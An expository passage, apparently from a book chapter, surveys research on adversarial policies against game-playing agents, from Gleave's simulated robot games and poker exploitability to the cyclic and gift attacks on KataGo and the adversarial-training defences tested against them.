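Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victims lost simply because they had never met an opponent that behaved so strangely. They had the victims play against one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move. Both opponents won less than 1% of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass, so strange behavior alone was not enough to beat the victims in those games. In the shoot-out they won 30% to 50%, which makes that game weaker evidence.

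A second control tested whether the attacker won by affecting what the victim saw. The researchers replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker. Against the ordinary blocker, blinding the runner raised the blocker's share of wins from 47% to 78%. An ideal reasoner would never do worse with more information, since it could ignore whatever didn't help.

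The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the activations of the victims' networks during games against an ordinary opponent. Under this model, the activations were least probable in games against the attacker. They were only slightly more probable against the random opponent, yet that opponent almost never won in two of the three humanoid games, so unusual activations can't fully explain the defeats.

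### How many inputs the attacker controls

Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim is easier to attack when the opponent controls more of its inputs, as some work on image classifiers had suggested. To test this, they compared two versions of sumo. The victim receives 24 numbers describing the opponent's position when the players are humanoids, and 15 when they are four-legged "ants". The attackers won much less often against the ants, but a four-legged body is also harder to knock over, so the difference may not be due to the number of inputs.

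Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, ran a cleaner test. In their game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to work it out by watching. At first, attackers trained on this game did no better than ordinary opponents. The researchers then let each player send the other one of 50 meaningless tokens at every step. The tokens had no effect on movement or reward, so the best policy would ignore them, but the attack now succeeded. It also worked with 100 tokens, and failed with fewer than 25. This change adds inputs without altering the rest of the game, although it also gives the attacker a signal it can send without penalty.

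### Why self-play did not find the weakness

In self-play, each player trains against an opponent that is also trying to win, which resembles adversarial training. It might therefore seem that a policy trained this way should already resist attack. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain what this reasoning assumes. They call a game transitive if every agent v has a rating f(v) and the result between two agents depends only on the difference

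f(v) − f(w).

In a transitive game, an agent that improves against one opponent improves against all of them, so self-play produces steadily stronger agents. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard counterexample. A learner that always plays rock switches to paper to beat its current self, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each switch beats the previous strategy, but after three the learner is no stronger than when it began. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any game in which two players have symmetrical roles and one's gain is the other's loss is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic.

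The sighted runner did better than the blinded one against the ordinary blocker but much worse against the adversarial blocker, so no single rating for each runner can fit both results. The robot contests are therefore not transitive, although they look it because a professional footballer or sumo wrestler reliably beats an amateur.

Self-play can also stop improving too early if it reaches a local equilibrium, where neither player gains from a small change in its policy. A standing blocker, for example, might gain nothing from crouching slightly and so never discover that lying down works. An attacker's training starts from a new random network, which is probably far from that equilibrium, so it can find strategies that self-play missed.

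### Exploitability

Game theory has a standard measure of this weakness. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium gives the first player the same expected result v*, called the value of the game. The exploitability of the first player's policy π is

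v* − min over opponents of v(π, opponent),

where v is the first player's expected result. The opponent that achieves the minimum is a best response. In rock-paper-scissors, v* is 0. Someone who plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Playing all three equally often has an exploitability of zero.

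When an attacker can act only through an opponent's moves, the rules of the game define what the attacker may do, so researchers don't have to choose a norm and a budget as they do for images. In finite two-player zero-sum games, defenders also have a known target that work on images lacked. Every such game has an equilibrium, and therefore a policy with zero exploitability.

Exploitability is a crude measure in games without chance or hidden information. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) note that a chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as one that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs to find the weakness.

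### Learning an approximate best response

Computing an exact best response means going through the whole game tree, which is impossible in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em because it has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Timbers and colleagues instead fixed the victim's policy and trained an attacker that combines tree search with a neural network. In games with hidden cards, the search uses the victim's policy to infer which cards the victim probably holds, so this attacker needs more access to the victim than one that can only play against it.

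A learned attacker may miss the best strategy, so its winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability. In small games, researchers can check how close the bound is. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent for Leduc poker with a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Exact best responses to the agent won a total of 4.78 over the two seats, and learned responses won 4.46. Random play was slightly less exploitable than the agent, at 4.74.

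A match against a strong opponent would not have revealed most of this weakness. Against a policy very close to equilibrium, the same agent lost only 0.72 per game, about 30% of what a best response could have won. An equilibrium policy limits its possible losses against every opponent but is not tailored to exploit a weak one.

The best method of attack depended on the victim. Poker researchers already had a hand-designed attacker called local best response, which looks only a short way ahead and assumes that the victim will call every bet. Against a hold'em policy that always called, local best response found 99% of the exploitability and the learned attacker found 69%. Against random play, local best response found 65% and the learned attacker found 99%. AutoAttack combines several attacks on image classifiers for much the same reason.

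Failing to find an exploit is weak evidence that there is none. In chess, the learned attacker beat a victim that had trained for 50,000 steps but not one that had trained for 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think their attacker never won a game against the stronger versions and so had nothing to learn from. The attacker also beat a Go program by exploiting how it handled the end of the game. These experiments took 68 specialised processors about a day. In Leduc poker, where an exact answer takes 30 microseconds to compute, the learned attack took 150 seconds.

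Testing agents against a best response can reveal a difference in exploitability that games between them don't show. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) compares two versions of an agent for competitive Pokémon battles. One chooses actions with counterfactual regret minimisation, a method designed to approach an equilibrium, and the other uses a form of tree search. They were almost evenly matched, with one winning 51.7% of 2,048 games against the other. The researchers then built an opponent that knows the agent's strategy at each decision and picks the best reply according to a fixed evaluation. This opponent's win rate was 34 percentage points higher against the tree-search version than against the other.

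Randomizing its actions also made the agent harder to exploit, according to the first version's own estimates of the payoffs. A best response would gain 0.117 per decision, on a scale from −1 to 1, if the agent always chose its most probable action, but only 0.0004 if it followed its full mixed strategy.

### Training against the attacker

One defence is to continue training the victim against the adversarial policy. When Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner in You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker's win rate fell to about 10%, but the runner lost much of its ability to beat the ordinary blocker. Training against both blockers reduced this loss, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, about ten percentage points more than before the extra training.

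The researchers trained a new attacker against each of the hardened runners. The new attackers won at least as often as the original attacker had, and they also beat the original runner, but they won differently, by lying where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that the hardening had removed the first weakness, and suggested training against a large and growing pool of opponents.

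Czempin and Gleave tested a simple version of that idea. They trained a victim against a pool of n opponents that differed only in their random starting weights, alternating between training the victim and training the opponents. In Laser Tag, a grid game where two players try to hit each other with beams, attackers learned to beat a victim trained by self-play in, on average, less than 60% of the time steps that victim had trained for. Against a victim trained with 80 opponents, they needed almost twice as many time steps as against the self-play victim. However, training the victim and 80 opponents takes about 80 times as much computation as self-play.

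Attackers that kept training still eventually beat the population-trained victims on average, while attackers' average results against the self-play victims got worse after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suspect that attacks on the self-play victims were less stable, and some of those victims resisted attack without any special training. The defence therefore only delayed attackers, but a delay could still help if the defender can limit how many games an attacker plays.

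In Simple Push with tokens, two opponents gave as much protection as 16. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows rather than directly on how many inputs the agents have. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, also relate population size to a game's structure. They compare a game to a spinning top, whose height represents skill and whose width represents the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among strategies at that skill level. Covering the strategies in such a cycle requires a population of opponents.

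### League training and the Street Fighter test

More elaborate methods choose the opponents deliberately. League training, which Oriol Vinyals and colleagues used for StarCraft II in 2019, has three kinds of agent. Main agents train against themselves and all earlier agents, main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters look for weaknesses in the whole population. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) compute the equilibrium mixture of the policies trained so far and train the next policy against it.

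Ding and three colleagues compared these methods in the fighting game Street Fighter II in *FightLadder* (2024), and Ding reprints the experiments in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new opponent, called an exploiter, against it. The table gives results for agents playing on the left and right of the screen. Elo ratings predict results between agents, and the game's built-in opponent was rated 1395 and 1541.

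| Training method | Opponents during training | Elo rating, left / right | Exploiter's win rate, left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-player | Built-in opponent | – | 99% / 99% |
| Independent learning | Current opponent | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale learning | Current opponent, with one side learning more slowly | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | All earlier opponents equally | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
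| PSRO | Equilibrium mixture of earlier opponents | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | Mixture that includes exploiters | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

The exploiter won at least 88% of games against agents from every training method. League training produced much stronger agents by Elo rating, and its left-hand agent should beat the right-hand agent from fictitious self-play about 96% of the time. But its agents were hardly less exploitable than those trained by independent learning, which uses no population. People could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and kicking low at the right moments.

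Czempin and Gleave found that populations increased the time an attacker needed. Ding reports how often the exploiter eventually won, not how long it took to learn, so these results don't show that populations are useless.

Even a policy close to equilibrium is safe only in the game it was trained for. Kujur studied attackers that remove some of an agent's legal actions. One of the agents tested played a version of Leduc poker and was trained with a method meant to approach equilibrium. It lost 0.13 per hand without an attack, 0.89 when actions were removed at random, and 1.89 when the attacker chose which to remove.

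### Partners, bystanders and difficult positions

When players share a goal, a policy trained to make its partner fail can refuse to cooperate. Suppose two people carrying a table score 1 if they turn the same way and 0 if they don't, and both lose 1 if either drops it. An attacker playing one carrier will always drop the table. The other carrier learns nothing from this, because no policy does well with such a partner.

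*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires the attacker's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. Dropping the table fails this test, but always turning left passes, because it is the best response to a partner who also turns left. In response, a victim that always turned right learns to vary its turns, which guarantees an average of 0.5 with any rational partner. In zero-sum games the requirement changes nothing, because the strongest attack is already a best response to the victim.

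To enforce the rule, Lauffer and colleagues train the attacker only to score well with a second agent, the manipulator, in a separate copy of the game. The manipulator predicts how the attacker's next learning steps will change its policy, then adjusts its own play so that the attacker learns to play in ways that score badly with the victim. They discard the manipulator after training. With this method, they found weaknesses in trained agents for several cooperative games without the attackers resorting to sabotage.

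Attacks on teams of agents also need careful controls. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier work in which the attacker took over one member of a cooperating team, because the team might have failed only because it had lost a member. In the paper's experiments, making one member act at random was alone enough to raise the failure rate sharply. The paper's attack works through neutral agents instead.

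Other researchers search for situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes one such method, MADRID, and applies it to TiZero, an agent trained to play a football video game. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and stores difficult situations in each, according to where the ball is. It repeatedly makes small changes to a stored situation, estimates how much worse TiZero does in the new version than a reference policy could, and keeps the new version if this gap is larger than before. One of the weaknesses it found involved the offside rule. Such a search can cover the pitch far more evenly than a single trained attacker, which may settle on one winning trick. However, the search sets up each situation directly, while a real opponent would have to bring it about during a match.

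## Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked played their games worse than people do, so their defeats might have shown only that weak agents are easy to exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tried the same kind of attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. David Wu released KataGo in 2019, and many players, including professionals, use it to practise and to analyse games.

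### Capture, life and scoring

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the empty intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board.

A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, and a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. A surrounded group that can't make two eyes is usually dead, but it can still escape by capturing some of the stones around it. The outcome then depends on which side runs out of liberties first.

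A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. People then agree on which stones are dead and remove them, and each side scores its remaining stones plus the empty points it surrounds. Programs often use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which skip the removal step. Every stone still on the board counts, and an empty area scores only if it borders a single colour, so a player has to capture dead stones before passing.

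### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes in a position and returns two things: a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Without any search, the network that Wang and colleagues attacked plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. It becomes much stronger with Monte Carlo tree search:

1. Start from the current position and follow a line of moves, favouring those that have turned out well so far and those that the network likes but the search has rarely tried.
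2. On reaching a new position, run the network on it.
3. Use the new estimate to update the average result of every move on the line.
4. Repeat, then play the move that the search has tried most often.

Each repetition of the search is one visit. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. KataGo learns by self-play, training its network to predict both the moves the search prefers and the winner of each game.

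### Training the attacker

The attacker has grey-box access, so it can query KataGo's network but not read its weights. Its own network is much smaller than KataGo's and starts from random weights. It plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own turns, because it needs to learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

Ordinary tree search would mislead the attacker because it assumes that the opponent chooses moves the same way the searcher does. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the search to draw a move from KataGo's network whenever it is KataGo's turn in an imagined line of play. This treats KataGo as if it did no searching. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of those turns, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

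An attacker that began with random play would lose every game to KataGo and learn little about how to win, so the researchers used a curriculum. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training. The attacker first played against an early, weak network and moved to a later one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. After reaching the strongest network, it played against that network with increasing amounts of search. The attacker could also learn from games it lost, because KataGo's training method trains a network to predict details such as who will own each point at the end of the game.

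Timbers and colleagues had independently developed a similar method. Their attacker beat a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program, in 90% of games without search and in 65% at 800 visits.

Beating KataGo by using more computation than its developers to train a better player wouldn't reveal a weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much computation they used to train the attacker and checked whether it lost to players KataGo would beat easily.

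### The passing attack

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It claimed one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily have captured them. KataGo passed without capturing them, and the attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the attacker scored its corner, while the scattered stones prevented KataGo from scoring most of its much larger area.

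Some Go players objected that KataGo had really won. In a game between people, the players would have removed the attacker's scattered stones as dead, and the attacker would have lost heavily. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo had trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules and was set to use them. The release notes for KataGo 1.8.1 support this answer, since they describe the program as more willing to pass without clearing away dead stones under other named rules. KataGo therefore did lose under the rules in force, but its mistake was about when to stop playing, which is little evidence about its judgement in the rest of the game.

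The attack also depended on KataGo doing almost no search. When KataGo used eight visits, the attack won 15% of games with the low-compute model of KataGo's replies and 88% with the accurate one.

The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass until its only legal moves were inside completely safe territory. The passing attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly, since the patched program won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used 2,048 visits.

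### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program and got an attacker that wins by capturing stones. It plays roughly like this:

1. It places a small group in an area that KataGo is likely to surround.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside.
4. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, which has few liberties, but plays elsewhere.
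5. The attacker fills the ring's last liberty and captures it, which usually decides the game.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often lowered this figure only one move before losing its ring of stones.

This attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search and 95.7% of games against it at 4,096 visits. It won 97.3% against the original program at 4,096 visits, so the patch had not created the weakness. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million. With so few games, the true rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. More search helps somewhat, but it is not a practical defence, since ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. The benefit is probably limited because the search relies on the same network to evaluate the positions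 it reaches.

Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days on V100 graphics processors. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the computation used to train KataGo's network. A later estimate of KataGo's training computation lowers the share to 10%.

Searching beyond 600 visits did not help the attacker. It lost to amateurs, and novices beat it when the researchers let the public play it online. The results form a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong players, and amateurs beat the attacker. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that such cycles become less common among highly skilled players in games like Go, but this one involves a program far stronger than any human and an attacker weaker than ordinary amateurs.

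### Other programs and human players

Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but a player this weak should almost never win, and its search was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of those of the program it was playing. In comments on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved*, Wu reported that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, all badly misjudged test positions with rings.

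People made better use of the weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of Wang's co-authors, studied the attacker's games and then played the strategy without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online Go server. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. He even won a game in which KataGo started with nine extra stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players later used cyclic attacks to beat several leading programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. Attackers can therefore study a program they can download to find weaknesses that also work against programs they have no copy of.

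The post's author argued that programs could no longer count as superhuman at Go if people could beat them consistently. A commenter objected that the attack came from a computer search that used perhaps 7% to 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training, so the human players should not get the credit. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and nobody credits the computer for their wins. Both can be right, because the commenter is describing how the weakness was found and the author is describing how easy it is to use afterwards.

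### Training KataGo on hand-made positions

In December 2022, after the first version of the attack appeared, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings already on the board. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as players sent in more examples. By May 2023, the newest network needed only 32 visits to beat the original attacker in all 50 games. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against that network, the attacker won 47% of games when the network used 4,096 visits and 17.5% when it used 100,000.

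Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. With no perturbation budget to test against, they proposed three standards for a robust program:

- The program should not make losing mistakes that an ordinary human player would avoid in the same position.
- An attacker should need a lot of computation to learn to beat it.
- The program should quickly start winning against an attacker if it gets more time to think.

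KataGo fails the first standard if it overlooks a capture that any amateur would see, even after 200 brilliant moves. Losing to an opponent who plays better Go does not count as a failure.

The original attacker won no games against a network that had trained on the hand-made positions. Further training, which took 8% of the computation used for the defence, raised its win rate to 92% with only a slight variation of its old strategy. A cyclic attacker trained against KataGo's May 2024 network won 75% of games when the network searched with 4,096 visits, and still won 56% with 65,536. It tended to use larger, more oblong rings than the original attacker.

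Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. They started from an early version of Wang's attacker, saved before it discovered cyclic play, and trained it against KataGo's December 2023 network. The resulting attacker won 91% of games against the network playing at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which they consider that network superhuman.

The "gift attack" exploits the superko rule, which prevents endless repetition by forbidding any move that would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo has a stone in danger and needlessly adds a second one beside it, which a human player would not do. The attacker captures both by placing a single stone, which KataGo could normally capture in return. But recapturing would restore the position from before KataGo added the second stone, so the rule forbids it. The attacker uses this to revive one of its dead groups. KataGo's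 network has an input that marks moves the superko rule forbids, but the rule so rarely changes the best move that the network may never have learned to plan around it. More search helped KataGo more against this attack than against cyclic ones, probably because KataGo needs to look only a few moves ahead to see the mistake.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The hand-made positions could cover only attacks that people had thought to add. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues used a program to find attacks. They started with the undefended 2022 network and Wang's attacker, then trained each against the other in turn. The victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself to keep its general strength. They stopped after nine rounds.

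Each version of the victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had just trained on, and kept beating earlier attackers. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though those attackers play Go badly. The last attacker in the series, trained against the final victim, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

A separate test used an attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds. It started from the same early version as the gift attacker and won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the victim's computation. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and more training did not help. This attacker had also learned to build rings, which the victim had by then seen in thousands of training games. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page of the project's published games, describes how the attacker first draws the victim into making bamboo joints,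 pairs of stones that face each other across two empty points. These are strong connections in normal play, but here they link the victim's stones into a long ring. The victim eventually filled its own last liberty when it could have played almost anywhere else.

The nine rounds seem to have weakened the victim in ordinary play. The original 2022 network beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues point out that playing well and being robust don't inherently conflict in Go, since perfect play would achieve both, but a network with limited capacity and training time may still have to give up some of one for the other.

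### A network without convolutions

All the programs that people had beaten with rings probably used convolutional networks, which pass information between neighbouring points. The third defence replaced the convolutions in KataGo's design with a vision transformer, in which a single layer can pass information between any two points. Tseng and colleagues trained it from scratch by self-play. It was weaker than KataGo with the same computation per move, but they estimate that at 32,768 visits it played as well as top humans. It won two of three games against professionals.

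Wang's original attacker, without adjustment, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. With further training, a cyclic attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged rings even on 11-by-11 boards. A much deeper transformer might do better.

### What the defences cost an attacker

The table gives the main results from both groups, with the later estimates of training compute. Each attacker used 600 visits per move. The last column compares the total compute used to train the attacker, including earlier versions it started from, with the total used to train the victim.

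| Victim | Victim's visits | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation as a share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | Cyclic | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 10 million | Cyclic | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 65% | 13% |
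| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | Cyclic, new attacker | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Cyclic, last in series | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Cyclic | 78% | 467% |

The percentages in the last column can be misleading, because KataGo's own training total kept growing. In absolute terms, the attacker for the May 2024 network took 3,671 processor-days, about two thirds more than the original attacker, and it won less often. The last attacker in the nine-round series took 7,337, more than three times the original. The defences therefore made attacks require more compute, especially against a victim that searches a lot.

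The defenses gave less protection against someone who already had a trained attacker. The attacker that beat the May 2024 network started from one built a year earlier and needed only about 290 processor-days of extra training. With little search, the network that had been through nine rounds of adversarial training was no harder to beat than an undefended one. At 256 visits, the new attacker won more than 60% of games against it after 500 processor-days, less training than Wang's attacker had needed to beat the original network.

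The attack on the vision transformer shows that a network without convolutions can have the weakness, but not that attacking such a network takes little computation. The attacker had used far more computation than the transformer, which had trained for only 563 processor-days. The additional training against the transformer alone took about 410 processor-days.

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers to find new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the victims to defend against known ones. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program, if researchers can find faster ways to produce them. They also suggest letting the victim keep learning while the attacker does, so that the attacker loses the advantage of practising against a fixed target.

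### Why programs misjudge rings

In Wu's explanation, a convolutional network might count a chain's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone, since each point can exchange information only with its neighbours. Each stone's own liberties could be added along the way. This would count every liberty once in a chain with two ends, but in a ring the total returns to its starting point and the same liberties are added again. A ring with three liberties might be counted as having six after two trips and twelve after four, so the network would evaluate it as safe when it is three moves from capture.

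He was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. In support, he found that KataGo usually judged a position correctly after he edited it to break the ring, even if the group inside remained surrounded. Wang and colleagues found something similar inside the network. Changing one stone to break a ring had little effect on the activations up to layer 25 but a large effect on a few channels in layer 26. Training on the hand-made positions changed the same channels.

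The vision transformer is evidence against this being the full explanation, since its information does not have to travel from neighbour to neighbour. KataGo isn't purely local either. In an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes adding a way for the network to combine information from the whole board within a single layer.

Still, a network's architecture seems to affect how vulnerable it is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a ten-block convolutional network with one that mixed convolutional and transformer blocks. Each network played 720 games against Wang's attacker, starting from positions in which a ring was already forming. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of its games and the mixed one lost 23.9%. But the attacker had not been trained against either network,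 and Tseng's transformer had also done well against the original attacker before losing to a retrained one.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play got stuck in a local equilibrium, where KataGo evaluates groups in a way that works in its own games but fails on rings. However, Ju and colleagues trained both of their 19-by-19 networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play, and the convolutional one still lost most of its games. This suggests that the weakness can arise without self-play, but the network was much smaller than KataGo's, so self-play may still have contributed to KataGo's weakness.

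Large, vulnerable rings rarely appear in either human games or self-play games. Wu estimates that they occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, and says that a notable case in top professional play is rare enough to make the news. A simple counting method would therefore be right more than 99.9% of the time, and training would put little pressure on the network to replace it. When ring positions began to appear in a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's games, its evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months.

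A lack of examples can't fully explain the weakness, because the nine-round victim had trained on many rings and kept losing to slightly different ones. The attackers varied the size of the ring, its place on the board and the shape of the group inside it. These differences look small to a person, and the defence is the same each time, but the networks seem to learn each variety largely separately. I think this failure to generalise, combined with the rarity of rings in normal play, fits the evidence better than either convolutions or self-play alone.

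### KataGo since 2025

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. He still calls the underlying problem unsolved. Races between groups to capture each other vary in how many liberties each group has, how many they share and how large their eyes are, and they can involve three or four groups at once. No collection of examples covers every combination, so the network will still misjudge some large rings in unusual settings. He says people usually understand the idea after a few examples.

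According to KataGo's training log, the first official release to support transformers came out on 29 July 2026, and the first transformer networks joined the main training run on 25 August. The highest-rated network is now a transformer, although the developers reported in September that training problems were probably holding the new networks back. The ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they would not reveal a weakness that only an unusual opponent exploits. Tseng's experiment is a reason to test the new networks against freshly trained attackers, but it used a much weaker transformer, so it doesn't show how the new ones would perform.

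Ordinary strong play is still a poor way to beat KataGo. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) covers a match that year in which Shin, the world's strongest professional, received a two-stone handicap and extra time to make the contest roughly equal. He won 2–1. Pelrine, a much weaker player, had used the cyclic attack to beat KataGo after giving it a nine-stone handicap.
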